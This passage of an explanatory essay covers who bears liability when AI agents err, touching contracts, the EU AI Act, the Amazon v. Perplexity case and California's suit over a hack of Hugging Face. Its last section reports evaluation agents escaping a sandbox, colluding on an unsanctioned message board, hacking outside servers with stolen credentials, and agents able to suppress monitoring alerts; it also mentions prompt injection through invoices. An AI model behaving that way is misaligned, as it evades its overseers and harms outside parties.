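On these figures, removing the confirmation check was careless. If a better model made only one error in 10,000 payments, the check would prevent only 500 euros of losses, and removing it could be reasonable. But the developer could instead keep the check for just the 5% of payments that are unusually large or go to a new account. That would cost about 63 euros a year, so removing even this limited check would be hard to defend.

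### The case for and against each party

Only the provider can retrain the model, and one improvement protects every agent built on it. A provider that had to pay for model errors would have a stronger reason to reduce them, and it could spread the cost over many customers. However, the provider doesn't control how much a mistake can cost. The same misread amount does no harm in an agent that only drafts payments, but loses 37,800 euros in one that also releases them. A provider that had to cover losses from both kinds of agent would probably charge everyone more, so careful developers would help pay for the losses of careless ones.

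The developer chooses the tools, knows the task and can test the complete agent. It also decides whether the harness can pay an account that isn't in the records. But it depends on a model it can't inspect or repair. Manufacturers face a similar problem with the parts they buy, and they often recover their losses from the supplier of a faulty part. A developer can do that only if its contract with the model provider allows it.

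The **user's** side saves clerical work and decides how much money to put at risk. If someone else always paid for mistakes, the company would have little reason to keep the daily limit at 5,000 euros. But the user usually knows the least about how the agent works. A bookkeeper can't tell from an ordinary approval question that the harness took the account number from a PDF. Responsibility also depends on whether "the user" means the bookkeeper or the company. Employers generally answer to outsiders for their staff's honest mistakes, but a bookkeeper who uses the agent to pay a sham supplier is personally liable for the theft.

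The best starting point is therefore to hold each party responsible for what it controls. For most wrong payments, that means holding the developer responsible. The provider should answer for safeguards that don't work as it described, and the company for limits it chose to raise.

### What the contracts provide

Between businesses, the contract usually determines who pays. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 left most of the risk with the customer, here the developer. The customer had to judge whether the model's output was suitable for its purpose and whether a person should review it. With some exceptions, the terms also limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A developer that had spent 3,000 euros on the API in that period could therefore recover at most that amount, even if the provider was clearly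 at fault. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

The company that bought the agent normally has no contract with the provider, so it has to claim against the developer, whose terms may contain a similar limit on liability. Before the agent makes its first payment, the company should agree with the developer on who covers any loss if the harness accepts an account number from an email.

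Providers also publish usage policies, which forbid uses such as fraud and apply to agents as well as chatbots. Closing an account for violating these policies can stop a fraudster's agent, but it doesn't repay the victims.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties by role, and it uses the word "provider" more broadly than AI companies do. A developer that sells an agent under its own name is the provider of an AI *system*, while the company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI *model*. A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses a system for work. If a company's own software team builds its invoice agent, that company is both system provider and deployer.

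| Role | In the invoice example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Document the model and give developers the information they need; for the most powerful models, also assess serious risks and report serious incidents |
| System provider | The developer | For high-risk systems, manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible |
| Deployer | The company that pays its suppliers | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs |

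Model providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

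Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of these duties don't cover the invoice agent, whichever date applies. They would if the company used the same agent to screen job applicants. A transparency rule, in force since August 2026, covers more agents. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier about a missing order number, the developer must generally have designed it so that the recipient learns they are dealing with AI.

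The Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't determine who repays a lost 4,200 euros. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so someone might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs. A company that paid the wrong supplier would have no claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses.

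### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and guidance that companies can choose to follow. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against prompt injection. In February, the center launched an initiative on agent standards, and another part of NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do.

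A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can consider what a widely accepted standard recommended, although the standard itself doesn't make anyone liable. If standards come to require that every agent have its own account, a developer who gave an agent a bookkeeper's login would find it harder to show reasonable care.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it deals with agents more directly than the EU Act does. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and independence before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, set up technical controls and testing, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly between an organisation's teams and its outside suppliers. For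 example, a company that followed it would have decided, before any payment went wrong, who sets the agent's daily payment limit and who checks changed account numbers.

### A user's permission and a website's permission

Some agents also do things that outsiders object to even when the payment is correct. The bookkeeper can let the invoice agent use the company's login to fetch bills from a supplier's website, but the supplier's terms may forbid automated visitors.

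The leading American case on this conflict is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity offers an agent, the Assistant, in its Comet browser, and users can have it shop in their own Amazon accounts. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. A label on the browser's requests would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, but Perplexity declined to add one.

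Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. For its federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court did not consider shoppers' permission to enter their accounts sufficient, because Amazon had not given the Assistant permission. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity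 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was not written with AI in mind and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

The court rejected the comparison with a key on 4 August and cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the reasoning:

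1. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company.
2. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's computers.
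5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation of the law, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by using an agent.

The court decided who had accessed Amazon, so it didn't need to hold that a shopper's permission can replace Amazon's. In his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote in which the court leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The court also stressed that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers wrongs like negligence.

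In the most recent ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the Assistant out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. New facts about the servers could matter, because the August ruling depended on which machines communicated with Amazon's.

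### Should websites be able to refuse agents?

Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a shop's refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity's position in court, replies that users operate the tool and Perplexity doesn't access the site.

Amazon's objections mix security with business interests. When it blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September, it complained that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Constantin reports that Amazon also objected to agents bypassing its personalised shopping pages. Those pages presumably help Amazon sell more. Website owners have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves, but their case for excluding every agent is weaker if the agents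 only do what customers could do by hand.

### What the ruling means for agents that log in as their users

The ruling protects some designs much better than others, because it turns on whose machine contacts the website.

| Machine that contacts the website | Example | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer | The Assistant in Comet | The user accesses the site, not the agent's maker |
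| The developer's server | An invoice agent on a virtual machine that an outside developer runs | Undecided; the developer has a higher risk of liability |
| The provider's server | OpenAI's Operator in 2025 | Undecided; the provider has a higher risk of liability |

A provider whose API only receives screenshots and returns clicks is in much the same position as Perplexity, so the court's reasoning should help it too. The developer running the virtual machine faces more legal risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents not to connect their own systems directly to the websites those agents visit.

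This advice could make agents less safe, because a successful prompt injection can do more damage on a user's own computer than on a separate machine run by the developer. Developers can reduce the conflict by running the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, as Anthropic does with Cowork. The website still receives the agent's requests from the user's machine.

No design removes the contract risk. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't responsible. Amazon could suspend a customer's account or perhaps sue for breach of its terms. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent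 ban.

The bookkeeper can remove most of the doubt about the invoice agent by getting the supplier's written permission. The supplier has little reason to refuse, since it wants its bills to be paid. If it refuses, the bookkeeper can download the bills by hand and put them in a folder for the agent.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

An agent can also enter a computer without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were OpenAI's own, in a cybersecurity evaluation, and not built by a customer on its API. They escaped from a sandbox, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In an August investigation, the evaluator METR found that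 about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" by OpenAI. The attack began in a test, but that word could suggest a faulty public product.

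On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from that conduct. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports his claim that the lack of safeguards led to the attack.

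The suit will test what an AI company should have foreseen. Courts often limit liability to the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have anticipated. The Los Angeles Times reports that California considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that nobody knew of the flaw its agents exploited, but that may not be enough, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A company that tests how well agents can hack has an obvious reason to consider what would happen if they attacked a real target.

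OpenAI's public reply may also help California. Its spokesperson objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it also makes it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

Some of California's evidence is weaker on what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a paper a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the break-in, so they show what OpenAI could have foreseen only if it already knew these things in July. They may still support an order to change OpenAI's practices now.

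In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI trained the model, ran the harness, set the task and was responsible for the sandbox, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a provider, a developer and a user. Even a complete victory for California would not settle whether OpenAI is responsible for what a customer's invoice agent does. The argument about foreseeability could still affect that customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic warn developers in their guides that web pages and documents can contain hostile instructions. A developer who ignored those warnings would struggle to convince a court that a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice was unforeseeable.
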